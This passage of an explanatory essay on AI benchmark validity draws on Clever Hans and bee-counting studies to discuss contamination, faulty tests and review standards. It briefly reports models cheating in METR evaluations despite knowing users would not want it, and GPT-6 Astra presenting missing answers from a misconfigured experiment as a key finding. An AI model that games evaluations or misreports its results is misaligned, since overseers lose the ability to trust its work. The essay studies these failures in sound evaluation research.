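Earlier tests with smaller blinders had been misleading. Hans strained to see past them, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. He was right in 72% of these doubtful trials, compared with 24% of the 25 trials in which he clearly could not see. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as ones without sight, which raises the success rate for that group to about 53% and makes it look as if Hans didn't need to see anyone.

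Pfungst eventually spotted the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner involuntarily bent forward a little, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped.

### Ruling out other explanations

Passing a test is good evidence of an ability only if a system without it would probably have failed. Suppose you think a model is equally likely to be able to solve a type of problem or to have only memorised published answers. If a capable model would pass the test 95% of the time and a memorising one 90%, a pass raises the probability that the model is capable from 50% to 51%. With new problems that the memorising model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises that probability to 90%.

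In colour-vision experiments, the main alternative explanations are brightness, smell and position. Each has a rough counterpart in AI testing:

| Cue in an animal test | How an animal could succeed without seeing colour | Usual control | Counterpart in an AI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | It picks the darker card | Grey cards of many shades | Clues in the wording or answer format |
| Smell | It follows traces of food | Fresh test objects without food | Answers seen in training |
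| Position | It always goes to the side that usually has the food | Random placement | Flawed scoring that rewards something other than the ability |

Experiments on counting have to rule out other cues that change with number. *Counting insects* (Skorupski, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2017) discusses an early study in which a researcher removed petals from flowers and found that bees visited them less. He concluded that bees were sensitive to the number of petals. But removing petals also made the flowers smaller and shortened their outlines, and the damaged flowers may have given off a smell that kept bees away.

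Image-recognition networks can also rely on the wrong cue. Some identify objects very accurately, but Voudouris and colleagues point out that their accuracy can collapse when an image changes in ways a person can't see. These networks mostly use superficial features, such as texture, that usually correlate with the object's identity.

Testers can look for this kind of dependence by changing something that should not affect the answer. For example, Huang and colleagues found that a model's accuracy at working out whom a sentence referred to fell by 15 points when the names came from another language. The model still did far better than guessing, but its original score overstated how well it would do with unfamiliar names.

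### Answers seen in training

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It has 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. A model receives a problem description and the code from before the problem was fixed, and it passes if its own fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the test and recommended that other developers do the same.

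One reason was the hidden tests. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features missing from the description. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the description.

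Faults like these lower the scores of models that can solve the problem, but they also make some successes suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the software it was fixing, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

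The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 problems were faulty. A model that solved all the rest, without inside knowledge or luck on the faulty ones, would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room for genuine improvement.

The other reason was contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's ID to give details of both. Because GPT-5 could see the correct fixes, OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much to the models it was questioning.

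This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but doesn't estimate how much this raised their total scores. The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, and the rest of the benchmark may have fewer faults. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a separate review page, also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

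### Passing automatic tests and passing review

Code can pass good tests on a new problem and still be unacceptable to the people who would have to use it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes running an AI agent on a small set of real tasks from METR's study of experienced open-source developers. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed manual review. METR also caught models cheating in its evaluations, even though the models were aware that users would not want them to.

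The coding company Cognition built a benchmark, FrontierCode, around the standard a reviewer would apply. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source maintainers, the people who decide which changes to merge into a project, wrote tasks based on their own projects. Each task has blocking requirements, and a solution that misses any of them scores zero. If a solution meets them all, its score also depends on qualities such as readability.

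In one task, the model has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a program. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same message either way. But if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, only the first line will go to the new place. A test of the program's current behaviour would pass this code, but FrontierCode fails it.

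Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, added larger tasks and stricter requirements. Some of these test thoroughness. If the user reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, for example, the model should fix both. Scores fell by very different amounts:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
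| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |

SWE-2 was less than 5 points behind Opus 5.5 on the old version and more than 21 points behind on the new one. The old scores made the two models look much closer than they are on harder work. The tasks changed in several ways at once, so these figures don't show how much of the fall came from the thoroughness requirements.

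Acceptable solutions can earn less than full marks, so a score of 45.5% also does not mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the model's changes. The scores depend partly on the judgement of language models, which do some of the grading. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a review of the earlier version, gives the verdict "Not enough info".

### Tests on real work

Epoch AI has compared benchmark success with performance on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In the October 2026 round, which covered 11 tasks and six models according to *The Epoch Brief*, the best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a 65% score is still a failure, since a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks.

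In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models with their token limit set too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic test that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report could have passed this work.

The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and none met the employee standard. High scores across many benchmarks were therefore not enough to show that a model could do this work unsupervised.

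The result is weaker evidence of how much of the work AI can do. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers drop tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always make models look less useful than they are. The tasks also come from one research organisation, and other employers may have different standards.

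### Making a success informative

Newly written problems are the most direct protection against memorised answers. Suppose a model can solve half of a benchmark's problems and has memorised the answers to a random 40% of them. It gets that 40% right from memory and solves half of the remaining 60%, so it scores 70%. On new problems of equal difficulty it would score 50%. Testers can check that the two sets are equally difficult by trying both on a model trained before the benchmark existed, which should score about the same on each.

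New problems can leak too once they are public. Cognition keeps its tasks private for this reason, and OpenAI recommends password protection for published ones. But outsiders can't easily check a private test for mistakes.

Minimal pairs can show whether a model is using the right feature. A minimal pair is two questions that differ in only one respect, chosen so that the correct answer changes. For example, the answer to "Is $7 between $5 and $10?" is "yes", but the answer to "Is $7 between $8 and $10?" is "no". A model that always answers "yes" gets 50% of the individual questions right, but it scores zero if a pair counts only when both answers are correct. Random guessing scores 25% under that rule. Pfungst made a similar comparison when he repeated sums, but he changed what the questioner knew and kept the correct answer the same.

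A transfer test presents cases that differ from those in training. Skorupski and colleagues describe an experiment in which bees learned to find food after passing a certain number of yellow stripes in a tunnel. The experimenters kept changing the spacing so that the bees could not rely on distance. When discs replaced the stripes, the bees still searched after passing the right number. In another experiment, bees matched patterns by whether they had two or three items, even when the colour, shape and arrangement changed. They did no better than chance when they had to match a pattern of four. The transfer tests gave evidence of both the bees' ability to count and its limits.

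Testers' expectations can also affect the result. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear him silently thinking the question. When he blocked the horse's hearing, Hans got 19 of 20 trials wrong, and with it unblocked, Hans got all 28 right. But when Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans sometimes answered correctly even when he supposedly couldn't hear. Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. Von Osten probably moved differently when he expected the horse to fail.

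In AI testing, the corresponding risk is that graders may be more generous or harsher because they know a model produced the work. They can grade blind if someone else removes the names and mixes the model's work with work by humans and other models. Blind grading doesn't correct a bad marking scheme, so testers should check that too. For FrontierCode, each task's author wrote four solutions of different quality to see whether the scoring could tell them apart.

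It also helps to try the test on a simple strategy that ought to fail. Lu and colleagues had task authors try to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. If they succeeded, they had to tighten the requirements. The task authors also wrote a correct solution that differed from the official one and ought to pass. Another check was to run the model's own tests on the original, broken code. Tests that passed there could not detect the bug that the model was supposed to fix.

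For a vision-language model, the simple strategy could be to answer without using the image. Fu and colleagues tested for this by replacing the images with a blank one. When judging which of two objects was closer, one model scored only 5 points higher with the real images than with the blank one, so most of its advantage over guessing did not depend on seeing the objects.

### Success by an unexpected route

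If a model gets the right answer, its method often doesn't matter for the tested task. A program that has only memorised two-digit sums is reliable for someone who needs nothing else, but it may fail on larger numbers. Similarly, Opus 4.8's warning messages work correctly now, but the reviewer is concerned about what will happen when the program changes.

Some unexpected ways of passing a test are useless even for the purpose the test was meant to represent. Hans the horse could give the right answer only when somebody nearby already knew it, so nobody needed him to work it out. Memorising the fix for an old Django bug is similarly useless, because the project already has that fix. A model that exploits a fault in the scoring may not have done the task at all.

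An ability can also be real when the method is unusual. Skorupski and colleagues suggest that bees may count by inspecting items one after another, whereas humans can recognise small numbers at a glance. Bees that still choose correctly when the objects, colours and spacing change can count small numbers, whichever method they use. Hans had a real ability too, though it was not arithmetic. He could detect head movements too slight for the people making them to notice, and he could do this with Pfungst as well as with his owner.
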